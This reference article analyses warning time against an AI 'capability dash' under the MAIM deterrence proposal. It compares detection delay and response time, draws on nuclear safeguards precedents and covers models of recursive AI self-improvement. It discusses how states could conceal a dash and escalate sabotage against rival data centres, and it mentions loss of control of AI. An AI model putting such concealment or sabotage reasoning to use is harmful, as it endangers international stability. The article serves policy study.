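# Warning Time and the Speed of an AI Capability Dash

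## The two durations being compared

Warning time is the time between when a state notices a threat and when it becomes too late to act against it. The term comes from military intelligence, where the threat was usually an approaching army or a missile launch. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the threat is a capability dash, a concentrated effort to reach a decisive AI capability before rivals can respond. Several proposals for keeping the peace among AI powers assume that governments would notice a dash and could stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best known of these, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disrupt any rival's bid for AI dominance. Whether such a threat can work depends on how long the dash lasts and how long other states need to detect it, understand it, decide and act.

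### What a dash consists of

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers do the heaviest computing during pre-training, when they feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and adjust its internal connections to correct its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, pre-training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One such stretch of computation is called a training run. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. They sit in data centres, large buildings that power and cool them. A lighter stage, post-training, then refines the model for particular kinds of work.

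Running a finished model, whether to answer a question or to write software, is called inference, and it uses the same chips as training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory's computing capacity as a fixed pool shared among customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. A company can move chips from its customers to its researchers by an internal decision, and satellite images of the building would not show the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders also know little about models that companies use only in-house.

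People worry about very short dashes because AI could do the research that improves AI. Much of that research is writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, which a good enough model could do. A better model would do this work better, and so help build its successor sooner. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates this software loop from slower ones that run through chip design and chip manufacture. New chip factories take years to build, but the software loop needs no new chips. Its main delay is the time to train a new leading model, about three months by the paper's 2025 figure. Improvements made in post-training arrive much faster.

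The fully autonomous version, in which AI systems build their successors, is called intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates its scale with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. This example is not a forecast. Experiments still take time and chips, and improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Davidson and colleagues give only about even odds that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. But even a loop that ran fast only for a while would be a problem for an observer abroad, because it could run on machines already in place.

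### From first sign to effect

A dash starts. Some time later a rival obtains its first usable sign of it, perhaps a satellite picture, a report from an informant or an odd pattern of chip purchases. The gap between those two events is the detection delay. Analysts must then work out whether the sign means a dash or something ordinary, such as a new commercial product. Leaders have to choose between protest, sabotage, a military strike and doing nothing. Whoever carries out the decision needs time to prepare, and the action itself may take days or weeks to bite. All of this, from the sign to the effect, is the response time. The rival acts in time only if

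detection delay + response time < dash length

where dash length runs from the start of the dash to the point after which disrupting it no longer helps. Warning time is dash length minus detection delay, so the condition amounts to a response time shorter than the warning time. If a dash lasts nine months and a rival notices it after five, the warning time is four months. A government that needs six weeks to respond has room to spare, and one that needs five months has already lost. The end point need not be the day the project finishes, either. Once a dashing state has copied a dangerous model to many sites, wrecking the data centre that trained it may achieve little.

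The steps after detection are easy to underrate. In *Strategic Warning*, Davis (2003), a veteran CIA analyst, explains that officials hesitate even when analysts have a sound case because they have other business to attend to, they remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, and precautions that prove unnecessary are expensive. Arms controllers have also treated the steps as separate problems. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of verification under START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty then under negotiation, which distinguished collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures.

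Nuclear inspection is the closest working precedent for comparing the two durations. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. They assume the state has already built its facilities, tested its processes and assembled the rest of the device. The agency uses these times to decide how quickly its inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of material.

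Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objected that the calculations left out the time needed to respond. The inspection goal for the most dangerous material was one month, longer than the seven to ten days a state would need to shape the metal, so a state could finish its bomb even if inspectors met their goal. Cochran thought even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and seven to ten days would not give the agency's staff time to write their report to its board.

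Gan applies a similar condition to AI, supposing that two powers have agreed to pause and the weaker one secretly resumes. The stronger power must detect this and restart its own research before the weaker one catches up, so detection delay plus implementation delay must be less than the catch-up time. The response is a restart rather than an attack, but the arithmetic is the same. In the model, catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, because computing capacity keeps growing while model development is paused. Detecting the breach after ten months would therefore be soon enough in the first case but too late in the other two. These figures depend on assumptions, including that capacity doubles every six months. The mechanism seems fairly general, however, since more chips can shorten a dash but don't by themselves help a government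 decide faster.

### When the clock starts

The start of a dash is harder to define than the start of a nuclear diversion, which begins when somebody removes material. A state might build a huge new data centre to train a decisive model. Construction takes a long time and produces visible signs such as cleared land, cooling equipment and a large power supply. If the dash begins when the machines are switched on, the first sign may appear many months earlier. The detection delay is then negative, and the warning time exceeds the length of the dash.

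Now suppose the same state uses data centres that it already has. It builds nothing new, and rivals may have known about the old sites for years. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip used as a unit of computing capacity), but may miss smaller ones. Finding a building does not show when its owners change what they do inside it. A dash of this kind might produce no outward sign before it ended. Even the construction site in the first case was weak evidence of a dash, since companies build large data centres for ordinary commercial reasons.

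The start is even harder to date because AI takes over research work gradually, and there may be no day on which a recursion clearly begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the step from acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage could be short. The essay also quotes Hendrycks's contrary expectation that a recursion would probably take months and be discernible.

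A dash can be dated from a secret decision, the reassignment of chips or the first fully autonomous research, and each choice gives the same project a different length. Warning time does not depend on this choice, because it is the interval from the first usable sign to the point of no return. But calculating it as dash length minus detection delay works only if both are measured from the same event. If the dash length covered only a training run but the detection delay started at construction, the result would be meaningless.

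The word "warning" can also cause confusion because it has two senses. Davis uses "tactical warning" to mean notice of a specific incident, including when, where and how an adversary will strike or, closer to AI, make a "menacing weapons breakthrough". Strategic warning is notice that the level or character of a danger has changed, well before there are signs of any particular incident. A rival's growing stock of chips and its progress in automating research give strategic warning that it could dash. Evidence that it has just turned most of those chips over to an autonomous research programme would be tactical warning that it is dashing. Only tactical warning starts the response clock as defined here.

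In practice there is no sharp line between the two. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, places an "operational or ambiguous" grade between them, for the period when preparations have become clearer but are still inconclusive. It treats the expectation of clear and infallible notice as a fallacy. A government that waits for certainty may use up most of its warning time in that middle period.

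Strategic warning still affects the comparison, because a government can use it to shorten its later response. It can agree in advance on what evidence would be enough to act, prepare its options and settle who may order them. Davis reports that some intelligence scholars argue a prepared government with no notice of a specific incident can limit the damage better than an unprepared one with notice. This may be true of a terrorist attack, after which there is still damage to limit, but it is less clearly true of a dash whose success would remove the means of responding.

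### Why averages mislead

Detection does not usually arrive on schedule. An informant may come forward in the first week or never, and an inspector may choose the right building on the third visit or the three-hundredth. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that a usable sign is equally likely to turn up in every month that passes without one. Let the mean detection delay be six months and the response time six weeks, or 1.5 months. To stop a dash of L months, the rival needs its sign within the first L − 1.5 months, and the chance of that is

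P = 1 − exp(−(L − 1.5)/6)

for any L above 1.5, and zero otherwise. These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation is this reference's own. Gan uses the same mathematical form for the chance of catching a secret advance within a given window.

A rival stops a 4.5-month dash 39% of the time, a 7.5-month dash 63% of the time, and a 12-month dash about five times in six. Comparing only the averages would miss this gradual rise. It would add the mean detection delay of six months to the response time of 1.5 months and treat the total, 7.5 months, as a cutoff between dashes the rival can stop and dashes it can't. The table also shows what happens if the rival cuts its response to two weeks, or instead halves its mean detection delay.

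| Dash length | Chance of acting in time | With a two-week response | With a three-month mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| 4.5 months | 39% | 49% | 63% |
| 2 months | 8% | 22% | 15% |

Better detection helps more than a faster response when a dash is long, but less when it is very short. With these inputs, the two improvements help equally when the dash lasts two and a half months.

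The same arithmetic helps in reading published detection rates. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers an evader who splits a training run among about 130 small sites, each behind the electricity meter of a larger host. The United States has some 235,000 possible hosts. For a run that takes up to two years, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. If finds come at a steady rate, a 95% chance over two years means an average wait of eight months, and only about a 31% chance of a find in the first three months.

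Power readings inside a known facility raise a similar difficulty. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the chance of catching concealed training builds up over many short measurement windows, so even the hardest cases are eventually caught, but possibly too late.

A constant monthly chance of exposure is a crude assumption. Exposure probably becomes more likely as a project adds people and chips, and a state that understands its rival's monitoring will choose the kind of dash that the monitoring is worst at catching. If some dashes give off no usable sign, a mean delay calculated from the others does not apply to them.

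The comparison needs several kinds of evidence. Deterrence theory helps to decide what chance of acting in time is good enough. Mathematical models of AI progress estimate the length of a dash from assumptions about research. Measurements at AI developers are firmer, but they describe ordinary work, and nobody has yet observed a dash. Detection studies provide detection probabilities for particular kinds of site. Past security crises are the best evidence on response times, while exercises and expert estimates cover situations without precedent. Rules now in force or under discussion show what governments could expect to learn, and how soon.

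## Deterrence theory: how much warning is needed

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by convincing it that the attempt would bring it too much harm or is too likely to fail. In deterrence by denial, a government threatens to wreck the attempt, and in deterrence by punishment, it threatens to hurt the rival in some other way. David Abecassis, in MIRI's essay on MAIM, gives arming a threatened ally as an example of denial and economic sanctions as an example of punishment. A government can impose sanctions after the event they punish, but it has to wreck an attempt before the rival succeeds.

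### Why MAIM has to work before the project does

MAIM relies mainly on denial. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, states respond when a rival bids for a "strategic monopoly", a superiority so complete that it would overturn even the nuclear balance. The most likely route to one is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Other states would fear the attempt because it might succeed and leave them at the winner's mercy, or because the rival might lose control of the AI it was building and endanger everybody. Hendrycks has since given an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line, but under the paper's broader original wording, a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. The trigger is therefore a judgement by rival leaders, and the time they take to reach it counts towards the response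 time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, in order of severity. Spying comes first, followed by covert sabotage that spoils a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities and threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down after each one, but it takes time. As Abecassis notes, a state may have to try a mild measure to learn whether it needs a harsher one. Three measures that each took a month to carry out and assess would use up three months of warning.

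The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. Submarines and other hidden weapons would survive a surprise attack, so a government doesn't need to retaliate quickly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made MAD work, including a visible attack, a known attacker and a retaliatory force likely to survive. They argue that AI lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are the wrong tests because MAIM is preemption, which doesn't depend on retaliation or even on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage.

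That seems a fair answer, but it makes the timing stricter, because a state that can't retaliate after a successful dash has no other recourse if the warning comes late. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, makes a related complaint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, and that MAIM makes such strikes the norm.

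The last useful moment to disrupt a rival's AI lead may also come well before that lead shows up as military power. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state with a large AI lead could use cheap automated engineering to build satellites that track submarines and interceptors that catch surviving missiles, until a disarming nuclear strike became possible. Rivals would probably see these projects under way, but by then the leader would already have trained the AI systems that made them affordable, and Pimpale thinks sabotaging those systems works only if it is done early.

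### Drawing a red line that others can see

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and to say clearly where it is. The deterring state also needs both a believable ability and a believable will to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must outweigh the rival's likely net gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

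A red line at intelligence recursion is simple to announce, but a rival could keep a handful of researchers signing off on each step, gain most of the speed, and still claim that its research was not fully autonomous. Abecassis expects the speed-up AI gives researchers to grow smoothly, which would allow "salami slicing", a series of small advances none of which clearly justifies a response. A rival might then come very close to the unwanted outcome without provably crossing the line.

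Drawing the line earlier, at developing models capable of automated research rather than at using them for it, creates different difficulties. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, and the line would catch ordinary commercial development. Developers also can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and they can extend its abilities considerably after the main training, so a foreign intelligence service would be trying to find out something the company itself did not yet know.

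Drawing the line at a recursion also leaves little between the permitted activity and the decisive capability, so the breakout time is short. Abecassis thinks responding within that time would take monitoring and speed that look practically unattainable. With the earlier illustrative figures of a six-month mean detection delay and a six-week response time, a rival would stop a three-month recursion only 22% of the time.

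Better monitoring would improve those odds. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, instead of relying on spying alone. Abecassis objects that this is circular. The threat is believable only if the state making it can tell when its rival crosses the line, and it can't tell without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. The state could threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside AI, until its rival allowed inspections. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

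The circle does not arise if spies can already see enough. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can begin with what states can do on their own and add a system of inspection later, and they describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. This is an empirical claim that may hold in some countries and not others. Jason Ross Arnold judges in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Better security would also reduce a rival's warning. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM might want American companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other nations can see in.

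Critics doubt the threat as well as the line. Mazarr restates objections first made with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Milder measures might not work either. Abecassis points out that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

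Some of the above understates the value of delay. Sabotage that sets a project back by three months gives the saboteur three more months of warning, which it can use to negotiate or prepare a harsher step. But a state that can only delay a project has to keep finding it and getting past its defenses, while its rival looks for the source of the leak.

### Short windows reward early attack

MAIM depends on a period in which a rival's progress is visible but not yet decisive. Arnold argues that rapid progress could shrink this period until a breakthrough happens before anyone outside can identify it. Some advances come from new algorithms, which leave fewer traces than chips and buildings do. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. A government that receives an alarming but unclear report can wait for a better one, though it may lose everything if the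 report is true. It can also attack, but that would start a needless conflict if the rival was only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the length of the window matters. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival is dashing. An attack would certainly stop the dash, and losing to the rival would be ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking. If attacking now causes one unit of harm, doing nothing causes two units on average (20% of ten). The government therefore attacks, even though there is an 80% chance that its rival is not dashing.

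If the government could instead wait a month, learn the truth and still act in time, it would attack only in the one case out of five that called for it, and its average loss would fall to 0.2 units. The extra month would greatly change its behavior, even though it started with the same fears and evidence.

Its rival can work this out too. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough is near, and concludes that it should attack first. Each side also has an incentive to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. Mazarr quotes Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Pimpale expects governments to shorten their decision times once they believe that AI may weaken their nuclear forces, even before anyone has built weapons that could do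 so. Responding faster raises the chance of stopping a real dash, but a government that saves time by skipping the assessment will also attack more projects that were never dashes.

### What the defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the breakout objection by arguing that most projections put the time a recursion would need to produce superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself bear directly on this empirical claim. Even if the claim is true, the range is too wide to settle the argument. With the same illustrative figures as before, a rival stops a two-month dash 8% of the time and a two-year dash 98% of the time. Elsewhere in the essay, they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it begins AI research at machine speed, which is hard to reconcile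 with rivals having plenty of time.

The projections may also measure the wrong interval. Disruption could stop helping before superintelligence arrives, once copies of a weaker model have spread, or it could still help afterwards, if the winner needed months to turn its AI into power over others.

Delaney adds that a slow takeoff might never give the leader a decisive advantage, so rivals would have less reason to stop it, while a very fast one could catch them unprepared. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Mazarr expects slower, more uneven progress, with superintelligence emerging from a thousand incremental steps and reaching some fields long before others. If so, governments would have ample warning but no particular moment that called for a response. This too is a forecast about technology, and Mazarr allows that leaders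 might act on a belief in sudden change even if it were wrong.

If a recursion proved too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis would put the lines much earlier still, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and would accept losing some of the benefits of advanced AI. If a three-month recursion needs a year of visible preparation, and rivals treat the preparation as part of the dash, their calculated chance of stopping it rises from 22% to 89%. In practice, this gain depends on whether a dash needs such preparation, and a state with enough data centres already running may not need any. It also depends on whether governments would enforce a line that ordinary commercial projects might cross, since each such project could cause the kind of false alarm that Arnold describes.

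Building a data centre deep underground would be hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that one buried deep enough for protection takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that hardened its projects in this way while refusing to negotiate would have confirmed its hostile intentions. Such construction would give good early warning of a long, well-defended dash, but not of one meant to finish in a few months, because a state planning a short dash would have no reason to build underground.

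Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive. No cyberattack has taken down the country's power grid. This example seems to offer limited support, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everybody would also notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could begin without anyone outside the building knowing. An ambiguous threat can still deter, but the state making it has to be able to recognise the act when it happens.

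Their broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early or mistaken attacks even without MAIM, which would at least add agreed escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections. This reply is the hardest to test because it depends on what would happen without MAIM. States would surely fear domination even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise expects the contest between the United States and China to intensify as the technology approaches. But an announced policy of sabotage could still make matters worse by giving each side a standing reason to prepare attacks and to assume the worst about the other's preparations.

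The record so far doesn't clearly favour either side. When Mazarr wrote, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. If so, the race had not yet produced the pressure to attack that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to it. But that would also fit poorly with the original paper's claim that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet sees threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, and leaves the question open.

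### The odds a dashing state must face

A threat of disruption doesn't have to be certain to deter. The question is how likely failure must be before a dash stops looking worthwhile, and arms inspectors have long faced the same question about cheating. Avenhaus and Canty, in *Compliance Quantified*, use statistics and game theory, the mathematics of decisions among parties with conflicting interests, to model the verification of arms control and environmental agreements. In the simplest model of this kind, a state that complies neither gains nor loses. A state that cheats receives a gain if it gets away with it and suffers a penalty if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating loses on average when

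p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain

and rearranging gives the threshold

p > gain / (gain + penalty).

To deter a dash, the chance of incurring the penalty must exceed 50% when the gain equals the penalty, and 90% when the gain is nine times the penalty.

For an AI dash, "caught" has to mean "stopped", since late discovery costs the winner little. The chance of acting in time then takes the place of p. Combining the threshold with the earlier formula gives the shortest dash that the threat can deter:

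dash length = response time + mean detection delay × ln(1 + gain/penalty)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table keeps the response time at six weeks and compares two mean detection delays. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of being stopped that deters | Shortest deterrable dash, six-month mean delay | Shortest deterrable dash, three-month mean delay |
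|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5.7 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 75% | 9.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 9 times | 90% | 15.3 months | 8.4 months |
| 99 times | 99% | 29.1 months | 15.3 months |

When the gain is nine times the penalty, a dash has to last about 15 months before the threat deters it. Halving the mean detection delay shortens this by almost seven months, but cutting the response time from six weeks to two shortens it by only one month. This is because a rival with so much to gain is deterred only if it is nearly sure it will fail, which depends mostly on how quickly the other side detects the dash.

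These lengths assume that sabotage always works. If it worked 80% of the time, the chance of being stopped could never rise above 80%, however long the dash, and the threat could deter a dash only if the gain was no more than four times the penalty. Doubts about whether a rival would carry out the threat have the same effect. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that China, if it expected American superintelligence to disempower it, would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. A US government that shared this estimate and counted such a delay as failure would go ahead for any gain above one and a half times the penalty. Delaney's overall estimate of the chance that MAIM dynamics slow AI by six months or more is about 25%, which also allows for the chances that China never expects to be disempowered and that the United States refuses to back down.

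False alarms raise the threshold further. If a state that complies still has a 20% chance of being sabotaged by mistake, compliance is worth less to it. The chance of being stopped needed to deter it then rises from 50% to 60% when the gain equals the penalty, but only from 90% to 92% when the gain is nine times the penalty. Innocent states need some assurance that restraint will protect them, so even a state that wants to make threats has a reason to support inspections.

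The odds of interception needed to deter a dash depend on what a state would gain by dashing and what it would lose if caught. A state that complies by merely staying short of a recursion keeps its commercial models and working data centres, so it has a great deal to lose from sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a state which halts its AI development loses essentially as much as one that suffers a MAIM attack, because either way it loses the programme. That is true only where compliance means giving up everything, in which case the penalty for dashing would be close to zero and the odds needed close to 100%. Moving the red line earlier lengthens the warning, but it also leaves a complying state with less to lose, which may raise the odds of interception needed.

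The gain from a dash depends partly on what leaders believe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a full-speed recursion would very likely end in loss of control, and a government that agreed would see little to gain from one. A government convinced that its rival was about to dash would see much more to gain, since standing still would no longer be safe. Some strategists would rather reduce the gain than strengthen the threat against a dash. Mazarr proposes that a country build up its ability to withstand AI-enabled attacks and to retaliate, which would make a rival's breakthrough less decisive. But his proposal also includes hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them from attack, which would make a dash harder to find and stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient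 instead of disrupting progress.

Nobody can measure these quantities with any precision. The IAEA describes the deterrent effect of its inspections as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects more deterrence when its detection capabilities are greater. Deterrence also depends on how likely the dashing state thinks it is to be detected. A government that hides its best sources to protect them therefore gives up some of their deterrent value, while a successful bluff may deter without any real capability.

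### Choosing a deadline: nuclear precedents

Nuclear inspectors avoid estimating gains and penalties. They start from the time a state would need to make bomb parts, and the agency's rule, which Cochran cites, is that detection time should approximately match it. In an older edition of its glossary, the IAEA turned this into three timeliness goals, which apply where it has not established that a state has no undeclared material:

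- one month for highly enriched uranium in unirradiated form, or plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel
- three months for the same materials while they are still inside irradiated fuel
- one year for material that needs further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, such as low-enriched uranium.

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has ruled out undeclared material, so a country that grants wider access may receive less frequent visits.

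IAEA safeguards also address salami slicing, in which a state takes small amounts of material that add up to a bomb's worth. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and calls it abrupt diversion when the state takes the whole amount at once. For plutonium, the threshold is eight kilograms. Inspectors look for protracted diversion by comparing the material that should be present with what they find over a whole accounting period. An AI inspector could similarly add up computing work to catch a large training run that a developer had divided into small ones. Research ideas also make each later run more productive, but there is no comparable way to add them up, and using them leaves no physical material missing.

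The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the breakout time instead of speeding up inspection to match a short one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3: Understanding the JCPOA*, limits on Iran's enrichment capacity, enrichment level and stockpile extended the time needed to obtain enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to twelve. Converting the uranium and building a weapon would have taken further time. But the limits were due to expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, even with full compliance, the breakout time would fall to about ten weeks from the deal's thirteenth year and below three weeks by the sixteenth. The deal did not last that long. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran announced its termination in October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Joint Comprehensive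 Plan of Action*.

Either approach could set a deadline for AI. The inspectors' approach would start from the shortest plausible dash. Inspectors assume that a state's secret facilities are ready, so the equivalent assumption for AI is that a rival already has the data centres and a model capable of research. If the dash took three months and the response six weeks, a 90% chance of stopping it would require a mean detection delay of no more than about 20 days. A six-month dash would allow a mean delay of about two months, and a twelve-month dash about four and a half.

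Under the approach taken with Iran, a state would accept slower detection and restrict its rival's means until a dash took long enough. With a mean detection delay of six months, a dash would need to take 15 months, as shown in the table. Limiting chips is the obvious way to slow a dash, but a fixed limit would become less effective over time, because better algorithms would let the rival do more with the chips it was allowed to keep.

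## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

Whether a rival has three or fifteen months to stop a dash depends largely on how fast research moves once AI systems do most of it. Nobody has observed this yet, so estimates come from mathematical models, most of them borrowed from the economics of innovation. The models track software efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. The same chips can then train a stronger model or run more AI researchers, which keeps the software loop going.

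But the easy discoveries run out, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that automating AI research therefore need not set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow. The outcome depends on whether AI labour grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

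### Doubling times and r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce this question to a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only about 41%.

It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Once AI does the research, each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. So

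time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table uses an illustrative four months for the first doubling.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | 13 months |
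| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 | 25 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7, 8 | 98 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, so ten doublings of software progress would take about seven and a half years at that pace. They take just over a year with r at 2, but more than eight years with r at 0.8, even though the first doubling in that case comes at twice the historical speed.

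An r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a short dash, because the dash's length also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of four months, ten doublings would take about a year even with r at 0.8. With r at 1.2, which counts as an explosion, ten doublings take two years when the first takes four months.

With r at 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than 14 months, which no real project could achieve because software must eventually reach some limit and new models take time to train. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, ten doublings would take 31 months instead of 13. The 31-month figure is probably too high, since one run can include several improvements and developers can add others afterwards. Training time still matters most in the scenarios that would give a rival the least warning.

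### Is the loop strong enough?

Economists estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with the research that went into them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate of progress as

rate of progress ∝ A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where A is software efficiency, φ describes how past discoveries help or hinder new ones, and λ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In this notation r is λ/(1 − φ). With a fixed human workforce, progress accelerates only if φ exceeds 1, which they consider fairly implausible. If AI researchers multiply in step with efficiency, φ + λ has to exceed 1, which is the same as r exceeding 1. They read earlier work by Erdil and colleagues as showing that this is possible, on evidence that is imperfect and varies between fields.

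Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stood in 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability that combines many tests. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is very roughly an r of 0.6 in the terms used above. They add that the return has been rising and that self-sustaining acceleration remains possible in the near future. Acceleration can also be self-sustaining for a while and then stop.

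Their estimate dates from September 2026. In November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a marked speed-up at Anthropic, a leading American developer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses what this implies for three links in the loop. The first link, from better models to more research labour, now looks much stronger than he had thought, because AI's contribution to research grew a great deal while the index rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He revised the second, from more labour to more effective research, only slightly, because a shortage of chips would matter there. The third, from research effort back to better models, looks a bit stronger. He concludes that progress after full automation "could still go either way".

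### From whether to how fast

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden model how fast AI could improve itself. The paper was published by Forethought, the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's paper. The model has three main inputs: how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden drew values for these from wide ranges and simulated the results. The range for r was from 0.4, where each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, to 3.6, where it takes about three-fifths as long.

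They estimate a chance of about 60% that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it makes more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, counting gains from both chips and software. Much of this estimate rests on judgement, as the wide range for r suggests.

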